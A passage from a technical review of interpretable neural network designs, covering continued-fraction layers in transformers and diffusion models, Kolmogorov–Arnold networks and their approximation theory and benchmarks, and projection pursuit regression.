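The new form would also make a ladder easier to interpret, though Pal and colleagues do not mention this. The derivative of f with respect to a_k is −((T⁻¹)_1k)², which is never positive, so increasing a_k can never raise f. Increasing a feature with only positive weights can therefore never raise f, and increasing one with only negative weights can never lower it. This holds for every input, whereas in the 2021 ladders it held only between poles.

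### Results on images

The clearest benefit of Spec-CoFrGeNet is in image generation. Pal and colleagues replaced the feedforward parts of a diffusion transformer, a model that learns to turn random noise into images step by step. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

| Feedforward part | Parameters | FID |
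|---|---|---|
| Standard, with expansion | 678 million | 1.447 |
| Standard, without expansion | 493 million | 1.626 |
| Spec-CoFrGeNet | 493 million | 1.606 |
| CoFrGeNet with late training | – | about 565 |

The older ladders learned nothing useful, and their training loss eventually became undefined. Just before that, the gradient grew about 100,000-fold from the later layers to the earlier ones. The new ladders trained normally.

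The fractions train well but improve the model only slightly. Removing the expansion from the standard model raised the FID by 0.179, and adding the new ladders recovered only 0.020 of that. Spec-CoFrGeNet has 27% fewer parameters than the full-size model and an 11% higher FID.

### How much the fractions contribute

The GPT2-xl results look better, but they don't isolate the effect of the ladders, because the models with ladders also have gates and the original GPT2-xl doesn't. Gates alone improve language models, and none of the 2026 papers reports results for a full-size GPT2-xl with gates. An older ladder design without a gate also did well, with a perplexity of 17.09, but it multiplied the outputs of two groups of ladders, an operation GPT2-xl also lacks.

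The fairest baseline has the same size and gates as the continued-fraction model but no fractions. The gated-layer paper reports one for GPT2-xl, with a perplexity of 27.74 on Wikitext2. Pal and colleagues give the same figures for a baseline they describe as having no gates. That baseline appears to have gates, because its reported size is 985 million parameters. By the usual count, GPT2-xl without expansion would have about 820 million parameters without gates and about 940 million with them.

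If so, the ladders would have to produce the whole improvement from 27.74 to 17.14, although five ladders of depth 5 have only about 48,000 weights per block, or 0.2% of all parameters. Even a single ladder with one division per block gave 17.16. One extra number per block seems unlikely to improve GPT2-xl so much.

The effect is much smaller on other models. The next table shows their average accuracy on the same eight tests. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained the Llama and Mamba-2 models, and Pal and colleagues trained the other two. Mamba-2 is an alternative to the transformer, Granite 4.1 is an IBM language model, and Llama-MoE is a small model with four feedforward experts per block.

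| Model | Original | Smaller, without fractions | Smaller, with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3.2 → 2.1 billion parameters) | 64.8% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Mamba-2 (3.2 → 2.1 billion) | 63.5% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| Granite 4.1 (2.14 → 1.1 billion) | 61.6% | 58.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-MoE (403 → 204 million) | 43.8% | 41.8% | 44.8% |

On the first three models, fractions add about one percentage point or less to a model of the same size. That is enough for models with a third fewer parameters to match the original Llama and Mamba-2, but not Granite. Llama-MoE gains three points. The GPT2-xl baseline is therefore an outlier, and a training fault would explain it better than an unusual benefit from fractions.

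The two November papers' GPT2-xl results also should not count as independent successes. One paper uses logarithms and the other restricts the terms, yet 11 of their 12 perplexities agree to two decimal places. Separate training runs of different models would almost never agree so closely.

### From explanations to fewer parameters

In 2021, continued-fraction networks were meant to be readable. IBM Research's July 2026 article *Replacing the ‘bones’ of transformer-based models* describes CoFrGeNet as an attempt to find more efficient and compact alternatives to the transformer and to explore what continued fractions can do. It does not mention interpretability. The ICML slides likewise list fewer parameters, easy integration and efficient hardware as the design's advantages.

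None of the IBM team's three 2026 papers derives attributions from a trained model's form. CoFrGeNet uses the closed formula for the gradient that the 2021 work used to explain predictions, but only to train the network. In the gated-layer paper, the team cites the 2021 work for the design's "favorable interpretability properties" and hopes these will help people decide when to trust such models, but does not test this. Spec-CoFrGeNet does not discuss interpretability.

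Reading attributions from these models would be difficult in any case. A ladder inside a transformer receives numbers computed by earlier blocks, and no single one of them has a known meaning. A formula for the effect of the 700th number on a ladder does not show how a word in the prompt affected the answer. Most of the computation also takes place outside the ladders, in attention, gates and ordinary matrices.

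Wang and colleagues still aim for interpretability with CFNN, which they call a "grey-box" model. But they compute its attributions with SHAP, a post hoc method that works on any model and does not use the continued fraction to explain predictions. SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over the orders in which the features could become known. To test what the models had learned, Wang and colleagues applied SHAP to models that predict the energy needs of 768 simulated buildings from eight features, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on physics. CFNN-Boost had the highest rank correlation with the physical ranking, 0.69, and found two of the three most important features, while an ordinary network found one. The ordinary network did best on a third measure, whether selected pairs of features were in the right order.

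## 2024–2026: Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, their training and their record

While the continued-fraction designs were moving away from readability, a new kind of network took it up. In April 2024, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed the Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Their revised version of 2025 gives interpretability as the original motive. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned one-variable function on each connection and plain addition at each node. In the first layer, node j computes

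h_j = φ_j1(x1) + φ_j2(x2) + … + φ_jn(xn).

Each node is therefore an additive model with its own curves. A single layer can't represent interactions between its inputs, but the next layer creates them by applying new curves to these sums.

A KAN's shape is the list of its layer widths. For example, a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two features, five hidden nodes, one output and 15 curves. Kolmogorov's 1957 formula corresponds to the shape [n, 2n + 1, 1], but the curves in that formula can be fractal. Liu and colleagues allow any width and depth, hoping that smooth curves will then be enough for most functions in science.

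### Splines and grids

Each curve has the form

φ(x) = w_b·swish(x) + w_s·(c_1·B_1(x) + … + c_(G+k)·B_(G+k)(x)).

The functions B_i are B-splines, which are fixed, overlapping bumps made of polynomial pieces of degree k. A grid divides the input range into G intervals, and each bump is nonzero only over a few neighbouring intervals. Training adjusts the heights c_i and the two scale factors. With k = 3 and G = 5, each curve has ten adjustable numbers, compared with one for a connection in a multilayer perceptron.

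The swish term makes training easier. Without it, every curve is locally a cubic polynomial, so three stacked layers form a polynomial of degree 27. In a test on a small network, versions with an extra term of this kind found the right curves within ten training steps, but the version without one did not.

A grid covers only a bounded range, and the outputs of hidden nodes drift during training. Liu and colleagues therefore stretch or shrink each grid from time to time to fit the values that reach it. They also start training with a coarse grid, use a least-squares fit to transfer each learned curve to a finer grid, and then continue training. Networks that start with a fine grid easily get stuck.

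Refining the grid eventually leads to overfitting. On 1,000 samples of e^(sin(πx1) + x2²), the training error of a [2, 5, 1] KAN dropped after almost every refinement, but the test error was lowest at about G = 50 and then rose. This network has 15 curves, so the number of spline coefficients reaches the number of samples at about G = 67. A [2, 1, 1] KAN, which has only three curves, could use finer grids and reached a lower test error.

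### The product as a small KAN

KANs can represent the running example through the identity

2·x1·x2 = (x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2².

A [2, 2, 1] KAN needs six curves to multiply x1 and x2. The first hidden node adds two straight lines to get h1 = x1 + x2, and the second adds two parabolas to get h2 = x1² + x2². The output node adds h1²/2 and −h2/2. At (0.9, 0.1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0.82, so the output is 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.09. Cubic splines can represent any line or parabola exactly, so the KAN can represent the product exactly. Liu and colleagues found that a trained KAN computes the product this way.

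No single curve in this network shows the effect of x1. To find the gradient with respect to x1, a reader has to multiply the slopes along each path from x1 to the output and add the products. The path through h1 contributes h1 = x1 + x2 and the path through h2 contributes −x1, so the gradient is x2, which is correct. The parabola from x1 to h2 on its own would wrongly suggest that the effect grows with x1.

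### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues read a trained KAN in several steps:

1. Train with a sparsity penalty. The size of a curve is its average absolute output over the data. The penalty adds up the sizes, plus an entropy term that is small when a few curves account for most of the total.
2. Prune the network by removing every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has a size below 0.01.
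3. Plot the remaining curves, with smaller ones fainter.
4. Replace each curve with a named function f, such as a sine or logarithm, in the form c·f(a·x + b) + d. The user can choose f by eye or ask the software for suggestions.
5. Train the constants a, b, c and d again.

For e^(sin(πx1) + x2²), the penalty left one useful hidden node out of five. The three curves that survived pruning looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After retraining, the network matched the correct formula, with constants of 1.0 and 3.14.

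The result depends on the strength of the penalty. In another test with five hidden nodes, all five stayed active without a penalty. A weak penalty left two nodes that were almost mirror images of each other, and a stronger one left a single node.

### The original claims

In 2024, Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs could match or beat much larger perceptrons at fitting data and solving differential equations. The 2025 abstract of *KAN* limits the claims about accuracy and interpretability to "small-scale AI + Science tasks".

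The strongest results were on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics. The best KAN had a lower error than the best perceptron on all 15, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. The table shows root-mean-square test errors multiplied by 10,000. The last row comes from a separate test on physics formulas.

| Function | KAN | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Legendre function (m = 0) | 0.5 | 174 |
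| Bessel function, second kind | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Bessel function, first kind | 16 | 55 |
| Modified Bessel function, first kind | 93 | 107 |
| Relativistic addition of velocities | 12 | 6 |

The perceptron was more accurate on several of the physics formulas, including the addition of velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv). But the KAN's shape was informative for that formula, because pruning found a KAN with two layers, while one built by hand from the formula's operations needs five. Liu and colleagues explain this with the known identity that the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), which uses only one-variable functions and a sum.

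Other results in the same paper were less favourable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a KAN with 100 hidden nodes reached 98.2% accuracy after 436 seconds of training, while a perceptron of the same shape reached 97.9% after 8 seconds. On one differential equation, refining the grid of a deep KAN from G = 5 to G = 10 raised the error from 0.000085 to 1.2. KANs also came second to last on a benchmark for recovering formulas from data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to KANs' ability to fit functions that have no simple formula.

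### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

Parameter counts make KANs look more efficient than they are, because evaluating a spline takes many operations. By the operation count in Yu, Yu and Wang's *KAN or MLP* (2024), a KAN connection with G = 3 and k = 3 needs about 204 arithmetic operations, compared with two for a perceptron connection. In an example from *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 operations, while a perceptron with 25 parameters needs 36.

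Yu and colleagues compared KANs with multilayer perceptrons, matching either their parameter counts or their operation counts. With equal parameters, KANs were better on seven of eight symbolic formulas. With equal operations, they were better on two, worse on one and about level on the rest. Perceptrons were better on six of eight machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets. The other text dataset had no clear winner.

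They then gave perceptrons learned spline activations. These perceptrons matched or beat KANs on every symbolic formula, and on the other datasets tested it made little difference whether each connection or only each node had its own curve. The KANs' advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come from using splines, rather than from putting one on each connection. A separate curve on each connection makes a KAN's first layer readable feature by feature, but accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer that arrangement.

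Yu and colleagues also tested the claim that KANs do not forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Liu and colleagues had based this claim on one-variable functions, where changing one part of a spline does not affect distant parts. Yu and colleagues trained networks on three groups of MNIST digits in sequence. With about 400,000 parameters, the KAN ended with 0% accuracy on the first two groups and 95% on the third. The perceptron ended with 74% and 65% on the first two and 88% on the third. Different digits share pixels and brightness values, so training on new digits probably overwrites the parts of the curves used to recognize the old ones.

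The 2025 version of *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment by Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), similarly concludes that KANs beat perceptrons only at symbolic regression (finding formulas that fit data) and run 1.36 to 100 times slower. It mainly synthesizes earlier comparisons, including the one by Yu and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to smoothness, arguing that splines suit smooth formulas while photographs contain sharp edges. This explanation is doubtful for image classification, because a classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input, and an edge in the picture does not create a jump in the function from brightness to label. Edges should matter more when a network learns a single picture as a function of position, yet KANs did well at that. In the 2025 paper, a KAN reproduced a standard test photograph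 with a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 decibels, compared with 22 for a perceptron with about as many parameters, though the KAN took ten times as long to train.

### Noise, speed and real data

Later comparisons mostly confirm that KANs require a lot of computation. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares KANs with perceptrons on 12 tabular datasets. The KANs mostly had about 16 times as many parameters as the perceptrons. Training a KAN took more than 30 seconds on every dataset, while training a perceptron rarely took more than five. KANs often took over 100 milliseconds to make a prediction, compared with three for perceptrons.

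In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best perceptron was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but the KAN was much smaller and trained faster. KANs are therefore not always slower to train in practice, because a small one may be accurate enough.

*Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) tested a KAN and a perceptron on the function z² + c, with noise added to the training data. At the highest noise level, 10%, the perceptron was three times as accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.024 against the KAN's 0.078. The paper still credits the KAN with excellent robustness. Its error rose by only 4%, from 0.075, while the perceptron's rose 15-fold, from 0.002, but the KAN had less accuracy to lose because it already fit the clean data poorly.

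### Making the formula part of training

A person can read three curves, or perhaps 15, but the MNIST network with 100 hidden nodes has 79,400. Depth also makes a network harder to interpret, because each curve after the first layer acts on a sum that may have no simple meaning. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) remark in *Symbolic—KAN* that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an ordinary perceptron. In the original procedure, pruning and naming the curves come after training, when the network may already have converged to a complicated solution. Two approaches from 2025 and 2026 perform these steps during training.

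Symbolic-KAN builds the choice of named functions into the network. Each unit starts with several weighted sums of its inputs and, for each sum, a mixture of library functions such as x, x², sin x and e^x. Training lowers a temperature that controls how evenly the mixture is spread, until one function has almost all the weight. The method then keeps one function and one weighted sum per unit, removes unneeded units, and fine-tunes the remaining constants.

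Each surviving unit in Symbolic-KAN is a ridge function, so the network is closer to a perceptron with a choice of activations than to the original KAN. As with a perceptron, a reader has to interpret weighted sums of features.

Faroughi and colleagues first tested it on functions of one feature, which cannot show whether it finds interactions. For x², it selected x in the first layer and x² in the second, with a relative error of 0.001%. This is about the easiest case possible, since x² is in the library. For sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4·cos(5x), the relative error was 0.8%, and the selected functions included the sine, cosine and 1/(1 + x²) that appear in the target. The resulting formula is explicit and fairly accurate, but it combines these functions differently from the formula that generated the data. The target multiplies a sine by 1/(1 + x²), while the network nests sines inside the other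 two functions and adds the results.

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, keep the spline curves and learn the network's structure instead. They start with more connections than necessary, including direct ones from every layer to all later layers, and give each layer its own possible output. Every curve and node has a gate that training can close completely, and a further gate selects which layer's output to use. Training minimises

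mean squared error + (log n / n)·(expected number of open gates),

where n is the number of samples. They tested eight combinations of these mechanisms on formulas, dynamical systems and real data. Closing gates on individual curves was not enough by itself. Combined with a way to choose the depth, it gave much smaller networks that were as accurate or more so.

The balance between error and size depends on the units of the outcome. With 1,000 samples, each open gate adds about 0.0069 to the objective. For x1·x2 on the unit square, the best additive model has two curves and a mean squared error of 1/144, which is also about 0.0069. Any KAN with an interaction needs at least three curves and a hidden node, and the penalty for its two extra gates exceeds any possible reduction in error. Minimizing the objective therefore selects the additive model and omits the interaction. If the user first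 rescales the outcome to a variance of 1, omitting the interaction adds 0.143 to the error, which is more than the penalty for the six extra gates in even the exact [2, 2, 1] network.

### Whether different runs give the same curves

Different sets of curves can give a KAN the same perfect fit. The product also equals (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4, which fits the same [2, 2, 1] shape. Here all four first-layer curves are straight lines, while in the earlier version two of them are parabolas. Two training runs could therefore both reach zero error with different curves for x1.

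The scale of the curves is also arbitrary. Halving all the curves that enter a hidden node, and compressing the outgoing curve horizontally to match, leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the sparsity penalty and makes the incoming curves fainter in the plot. Repeating this enough times would bring them below the pruning threshold, even though the node is as important as before. Curve size is therefore an unreliable measure of a feature's importance unless one fixes the scale first.

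*On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that centring a KAN's curves does not make them unique, although centring is enough for an additive model with independent features. If the network has a single hidden node and certain conditions hold, the curves are unique up to a common scale and separate vertical shifts. This guarantee does not extend to networks with several hidden nodes, such as the two-node network that represents the product.

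In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) studied how much this instability matters in practice by training KANs on ten physics formulas with different random seeds, widths, penalties and numbers of pruning rounds. The standard method, which separately replaces each curve with the named function that fits it best, often produced different formulas after small changes. Several functions can fit the same short stretch of curve almost equally well, and a wrong choice for one curve distorts the input to the next.

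The alternative method tests each candidate function inside the network. It starts with the most important curve, tries all 25 functions in the library, briefly retrains the whole network with each, and keeps the one with the lowest overall error. On the formula for kinetic energy, the standard method had an average squared error of 1,310 over three seeds (standard deviation 2,210), compared with 0.7 (standard deviation 0.4) for the alternative.

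The largest improvement was on the friction law F = μN, a plain product like the running example. The standard method had a median squared error of 9.49, even though these KANs had extra nodes that multiply their inputs directly. Testing functions inside a KAN with a different type of curve reduced the median error to 0.021. But on three of the ten formulas, replacing curves separately in that other type of KAN gave the lowest median error.

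Sovrano and colleagues measured stability mainly by prediction error and judged the agreement between formulas only qualitatively, so we cannot tell from their results how often two runs recover the same law. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 25 candidates and 100 training steps for each, it takes 2,500 steps per curve, or 37,500 for the 15 curves of a [2, 5, 1] KAN. For the MNIST network, which has 79,400 curves, it would take about 200 million.

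## 2024–2026: What has been proved about Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov's theorem does not apply directly to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), so their universality must be proved separately. The theorem's exact two-layer formula may require fractal curves, whereas KANs use smooth splines.

KANs of shape [n, 2n + 1, 1] are universal approximators if the spline grid can be as fine as necessary. To prove this, one can replace each one-variable function in Kolmogorov's formula with a close spline approximation, much as Kurkova did with sums of sigmoids in 1991. But this proof gives no useful limit on the grid size.

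### The 2024 approximation theorem

Liu and colleagues proved a theorem with a definite rate, at the price of a strong assumption. Suppose the target f is itself a KAN whose curves are all k + 1 times continuously differentiable. For every grid size G, replacing these curves with suitable splines of degree k then gives a network with

largest error ≤ C·G^(−(k+1)).

The constant C depends on f and on the chosen way of writing it as a KAN, but not on G. For the usual cubic splines, k is 3, so doubling the number of grid intervals divides the bound by 16. The theorem also covers derivatives, which are important for solving differential equations, but the bound shrinks more slowly for them, losing one power of G with each order of differentiation.

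The proof replaces one layer at a time. Standard spline theory bounds the error on a single smooth curve by a multiple of G^(−(k+1)). Each replacement changes the network's output by at most a multiple of the same quantity, and the total error is at most the sum of these changes.

The number of features is missing from the exponent because each spline divides up an interval, never a box. One of Liu and colleagues' examples has 100 features:

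f = exp((sin²(πx1/2) + … + sin²(πx100/2))/100).

This is a [100, 1, 1] KAN with 101 curves. With ten grid intervals per curve, it has 1,313 spline coefficients, while a lookup table with ten cells per feature would have 10^100 entries. If a method uses only the smoothness of the target, its error typically falls as P^(−(k+1)/n), where P is the number of parameters and n the number of features. For n = 100 and k = 3, halving the error then takes about 34 million times as many parameters, compared with 1.19 times as many by the KAN theorem.

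### Where the number of features can hide

Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, points out that the 2024 theorem does not establish universality, because it assumes the target is already built from sums and compositions of differentiable one-variable functions. Any such target is differentiable, so the assumption excludes continuous functions such as max(x1, x2), which has a crease where x1 = x2.

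For targets that qualify, the constant C can still depend on the number of features. If each of n curves entering a node has an error of δ, their sum can be wrong by n·δ, and a steep curve in the next layer magnifies this further. In the 100-feature example, dividing by 100 cancels the error growth from summing. Errors can also grow with depth. If every curve has a slope of 2, an error in the first of ten layers can grow 512-fold by the output, even with only one node per layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that C depends on the number of features and leave the details to future work.

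The number of curves in a KAN can also grow. Every polynomial meets the theorem's assumption, because a KAN can build products from squares. But a general polynomial of degree 6 in 40 features has 9.4 million coefficients, and a KAN shape that can represent all such polynomials needs at least as many adjustable numbers. The theorem's rate doesn't account for this growth, because it applies to a fixed shape as the grid becomes finer.

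Writing a function with smooth curves may also take more than the two layers in Kolmogorov's formula. For example, e^(sin(x1² + x2²) + sin(x3² + x4²)) can be written with three layers of smooth curves, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it can't be written with two.

### Which curves are enough

Ismailov proves that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks can be universal even when each connection can carry only a straight line a·t + b or one fixed continuous function σ. With unlimited depth, these networks are universal if and only if σ is not a straight line. If σ is a straight line, the whole network can only compute linear functions. With exactly two hidden layers, and therefore three layers of curves, the networks are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

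When σ is not a polynomial, the proof chooses the KAN's connections so that it becomes a perceptron with one hidden layer and activation σ. In the first layer, the connections are straight lines, which add up to a weighted sum plus a constant at each hidden node. In the second layer, each of these nodes connects through σ to its own node, and all other connections carry the zero function. In the third layer, straight lines form a weighted sum of the results. The 1993 theorem of Leshno and colleagues on such perceptrons then completes the proof.

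When σ is a polynomial, the proof builds multiplication instead:

1. Two KANs can run side by side inside a larger one. If one has fewer layers, connections that pass their input on unchanged make up the difference. A final layer can then add the two outputs or multiply them by constants.
2. Differences between shifted copies of σ reduce its degree to 2. For σ(t) = t³, one difference is enough, since (t + 1)³ − t³ = 3t² + 3t + 1. Subtracting 3t + 1 and dividing by 3 leaves t².
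3. Squares give the product of the outputs f and g of any two KANs, through the identity 2·f·g = (f + g)² − f² − g², which Liu and colleagues found at work in a KAN trained on x1·x2.
4. The family now contains the constants and the features and is closed under sums and products, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies.

The 1993 criterion for perceptrons excludes all polynomial activations, while Ismailov's criterion for deep KANs excludes only straight lines. The difference comes from depth, not from putting curves on connections. If σ is a polynomial of degree m, three layers of curves produce polynomials of degree at most m³, so they cannot be universal, and a one-layer perceptron fails for the same reason. Adding layers raises the limit on degree, in perceptrons as well as KANs. With the activation t², for example, deep perceptrons can form products from squares, and they can pass a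 value on unchanged because ((t + 1)² − t² − 1)/2 = t.

Ismailov also shows that KANs with splines remain universal when the degree and the grid are fixed in advance. He credits this to depth, but two layers of curves are enough here too. A spline that bends at a grid point inside its range is not a polynomial, so perceptrons with one hidden layer that use it as their activation are universal. A two-layer KAN can imitate any of these perceptrons if the weighted sums are scaled to stay on the grid. Two-layer KANs can therefore become universal either by keeping 2n + 1 hidden nodes and refining the grid, or by keeping the grid fixed and adding hidden nodes. The second method produces a perceptron written as a KAN. Its first-layer curves are all straight lines, so plotting them is no more informative than listing the perceptron's weights.

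The most extreme version needs only five straight lines (0, 1, t, −t and t/2) and any σ that is not a polynomial. To multiply by 3/8, for example, the network halves a value three times and adds three copies of the result. Any other weight can be approximated by a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Such a network has no adjustable numbers, only a choice of six curves for each connection. Each curve is easy to read, but the function the network computes is hard to see because it depends on how the curves are connected. It is still unknown whether fewer than five lines would be enough, or whether one finite set of lines works for every σ, including polynomials.

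### How KANs and perceptrons imitate each other

In *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024) worked out how network size changes when a multilayer perceptron is converted into a KAN or vice versa. The perceptrons use the activation max(0, t)^k, which is ReLU for k = 1, and the KANs use splines of degree k.

Converting a perceptron into a KAN increases the number of parameters by only a small factor. Each perceptron layer becomes two KAN layers of the same width, one that computes the weighted sums with straight lines and one that applies the activation. Two grid intervals per curve are enough. For example, a ReLU layer with ten inputs and ten neurons has 110 parameters, and the two KAN layers that replace it have 600, from 200 curves with three coefficients each.

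Replacing a KAN with a perceptron takes more neurons than the reverse. A spline is a sum of shifted copies of max(0, t)^k, one for each grid point, including some beyond the ends of the range. A KAN layer of width W has W² splines, so the perceptron needs (G + 2k + 1)·W² neurons to replace it. With W = 10, G = 10 and k = 3, the KAN layer has 1,300 coefficients and the perceptron has 1,700 neurons per layer. Fully connecting two such perceptron layers takes 2.9 million weights.

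The abstract gives the increase in parameters as a factor of the grid size G, but the theorem's sizes give a factor of about G·W². Most of the extra weights are redundant because each neuron only has to take input from one node of the KAN and contribute to one other. If the ten sums remain separate nodes and one counts only the connections in use, each neuron needs an input weight, a shift and an output weight, for a total of 5,100 numbers in the layer. The conversion also requires KANs without the swish term, which these perceptrons cannot reproduce exactly.

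Universality is therefore no reason to choose one design over the other, and parameter count is only a limited one. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: Curse of Dimensionality and Structural Bias* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a spline KAN with P coefficients converts into a fully connected perceptron with at most a constant times P² parameters. Converting a perceptron into a spline KAN increases the parameter count by only a constant factor for a fixed k, so neither design can need exponentially more parameters than the other for the same function. A factor of P can still be decisive in practice, and Mukherjee and Talukdar note that the two designs' approximation rates and efficiency have yet to be rigorously compared.

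Converting between a KAN and a perceptron does not preserve readability. A KAN with three simple curves becomes a perceptron with dozens of neurons, and a perceptron becomes a KAN with many straight lines.

### KANs and the curse of dimensionality

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in required model size as the number of features increases. Liu and colleagues write that KANs avoid the curse when the target function has a smooth KAN form, but note that no method can avoid it for general classes of smooth functions. Ni and colleagues have since quantified this limit for spline KANs of any depth.

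Their theorem concerns all functions of n features on the unit cube whose values and partial derivatives up to order r are at most 1 in size. Suppose a KAN of some fixed shape and grid size can approximate each of these functions to within ε, using different coefficients for each. The number of coefficients P must then satisfy

P ≥ c·(ε0/ε)^(n/(4r)),

where neither c nor ε0 depends on n. For any fixed tolerance below ε0, P grows at least exponentially with the number of features.

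The proof divides the cube into N^n small cells and places a smooth bump of height 3ε in any selection of them. The limit on the derivatives allows N to be roughly ε^(−1/r). A network within ε of such a function must be above 3ε/2 at the centre of every cell with a bump and below 3ε/2 at the other centres, so the KAN must be able to produce every pattern of high and low values on N^n points. A perceptron with P weights and an activation made of polynomial pieces can do this on at most about P² points. A KAN with P coefficients converts into a perceptron with about P² weights, so it can do this on at most about P⁴ points. Hence P⁴ must be at least about N^n, which means P must be at least about ε^(−n/(4r)).

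For r = 1, the proof gives an ε0 of about 0.08, so at a tolerance of 0.005 the bound doubles with every added feature. For r = 2, ε0 is below 0.0004, so the exponential bound applies only at very high accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover KANs with a swish term, which Liu and colleagues normally include. That term adds two numbers per curve, which seems unlikely to remove the curse of dimensionality. *Discovering Dynamics with Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) had already given a lower bound for KANs with two layers.

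Wang, Siegel and colleagues use the conversion of perceptrons to show that very deep KANs of fixed width can reach an error of about P^(−2r/n) on functions of this kind, which gives an upper bound. With 20 features and r = 1, the two bounds together mean that halving the error eventually multiplies the number of coefficients needed by between 32 and 1,024. The upper bound is not achievable in practice, because it requires storing the coefficients with ever greater precision.

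Kratsios and Furuya (2025) study Besov spaces in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: Approximation and Learning Guarantees for Functions and their Derivatives*. These spaces group functions by their average smoothness over a region, with degrees of smoothness that can be fractional, so they can include functions with isolated kinks. The paper's networks apply learned splines to weighted sums and have extra connections that bypass the splines, so they are closer to perceptrons with learned activations than to the original KANs. Kratsios and Furuya show that these networks can exactly reproduce products of splines, with one spline per feature. Sums of such products can approximate every function in the space, along with its derivatives up to a lower degree of smoothness.

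The stated parameter count has no n in the exponent, which would avoid the curse of dimensionality for a very broad class of functions. But the proof counts 2^j splines at the j-th level of refinement, whereas a grid over n features has about 2^(jn). For three features at level 4, the proof counts 16 splines instead of 4,096. With this corrected, the number of parameters is roughly ε^(−n/(s − α)), where s is the smoothness of the target and α is the smoothness up to which the approximation has to match. This rate is still subject to the curse, like any other rate for such classes.

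Kratsios and Furuya also call their estimate of the necessary number of training examples dimension-free, although it grows roughly as ε^(−2 − n/α), where n is the number of features and α is now the target's smoothness. For ten features, the exponent is −12 if α is 1 and −3 if α is 10. The curse of dimensionality disappears only if α grows at least in proportion to n. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* obtains a learning rate without n in the exponent, but again for targets that are KANs with smooth curves.

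Perceptrons can also avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target has a suitable structure. Ni and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio about functions that combine n features in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A perceptron whose connections follow the same tree needs about (n − 1)·ε^(−2/r) neurons to reach error ε, where r is the smoothness of the two-variable functions in the tree. The 2 in the exponent is the number of inputs to each step. A KAN's rate has a better exponent, with a 1 in place of the 2, because its theorem makes the stronger assumption that every step in the target except addition has only one input.

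### Which targets suit a KAN

Ni and colleagues also tested which target functions KANs fit better than perceptrons when both have the same number of parameters. They first built KANs directly from the known formulas for four of the functions on which Liu and colleagues had found that KANs improve much faster than perceptrons. They then converted these KANs into perceptrons with the activation max(0, t)³ that compute exactly the same functions. The converted perceptrons had more parameters, but they show that perceptrons can reach these accuracies, even though training did not find such solutions in 2024.

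Next they trained both designs on targets that were sums of terms, each applying a curve to a weighted sum of some of the features. KANs were far more accurate when each weighted sum contained only one feature, making the target additive. Their lead shrank sharply once the terms combined several features, and at small parameter counts perceptrons were often better. In the main example, with 16 features and squares as the curves, KANs led again at the largest sizes. KANs therefore have the clearest advantage on targets that an additive model could also represent.

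Ordinary neural networks usually learn slow variations in the target function long before rapid ones. Wang, Siegel and colleagues prove that in a single-layer KAN, which is an additive model, gradient descent learns both at comparable speeds, however fine the grid. For deeper KANs, they have only experimental evidence of this. They suggest that this behavior also helps explain why KANs are more prone to fitting noise.

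The last test by Ni and colleagues used the MNIST digits with randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise. With up to 500,000 parameters, a ReLU perceptron fitted all 60,000 labels, while a spline KAN fitted 19.4%, where guessing would give about 10%. With the correct labels, the perceptron reached 98.6% on test images and the KAN reached 97.3%. A KAN uses several parameters for every connection and so has fewer nodes for the same total, which may account for part of the difference.

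## 1981–2026: Additive networks on learned projections

Ni and colleagues compared KANs with perceptrons on targets that included sums of curves, each applied to a weighted sum of several features. An older family of models has the same form. Training fits both the curves and the weighted sums, called projections, so the model is additive in the projections instead of the original features.

### Projection pursuit

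The earliest method for fitting such a model was projection pursuit regression, which Friedman and Stuetzle described in *Projection Pursuit Regression* (1981). It adds one term at a time:

1. Take a candidate projection and smooth the remaining errors against it to get a curve.
2. Calculate the fraction of the remaining variance that the curve explains, and search for the projection with the largest fraction.
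3. Add that projection and its curve to the model, and readjust the earlier curves by backfitting.
4. Stop when the next term would explain too little, for example less than 10% of what remains.

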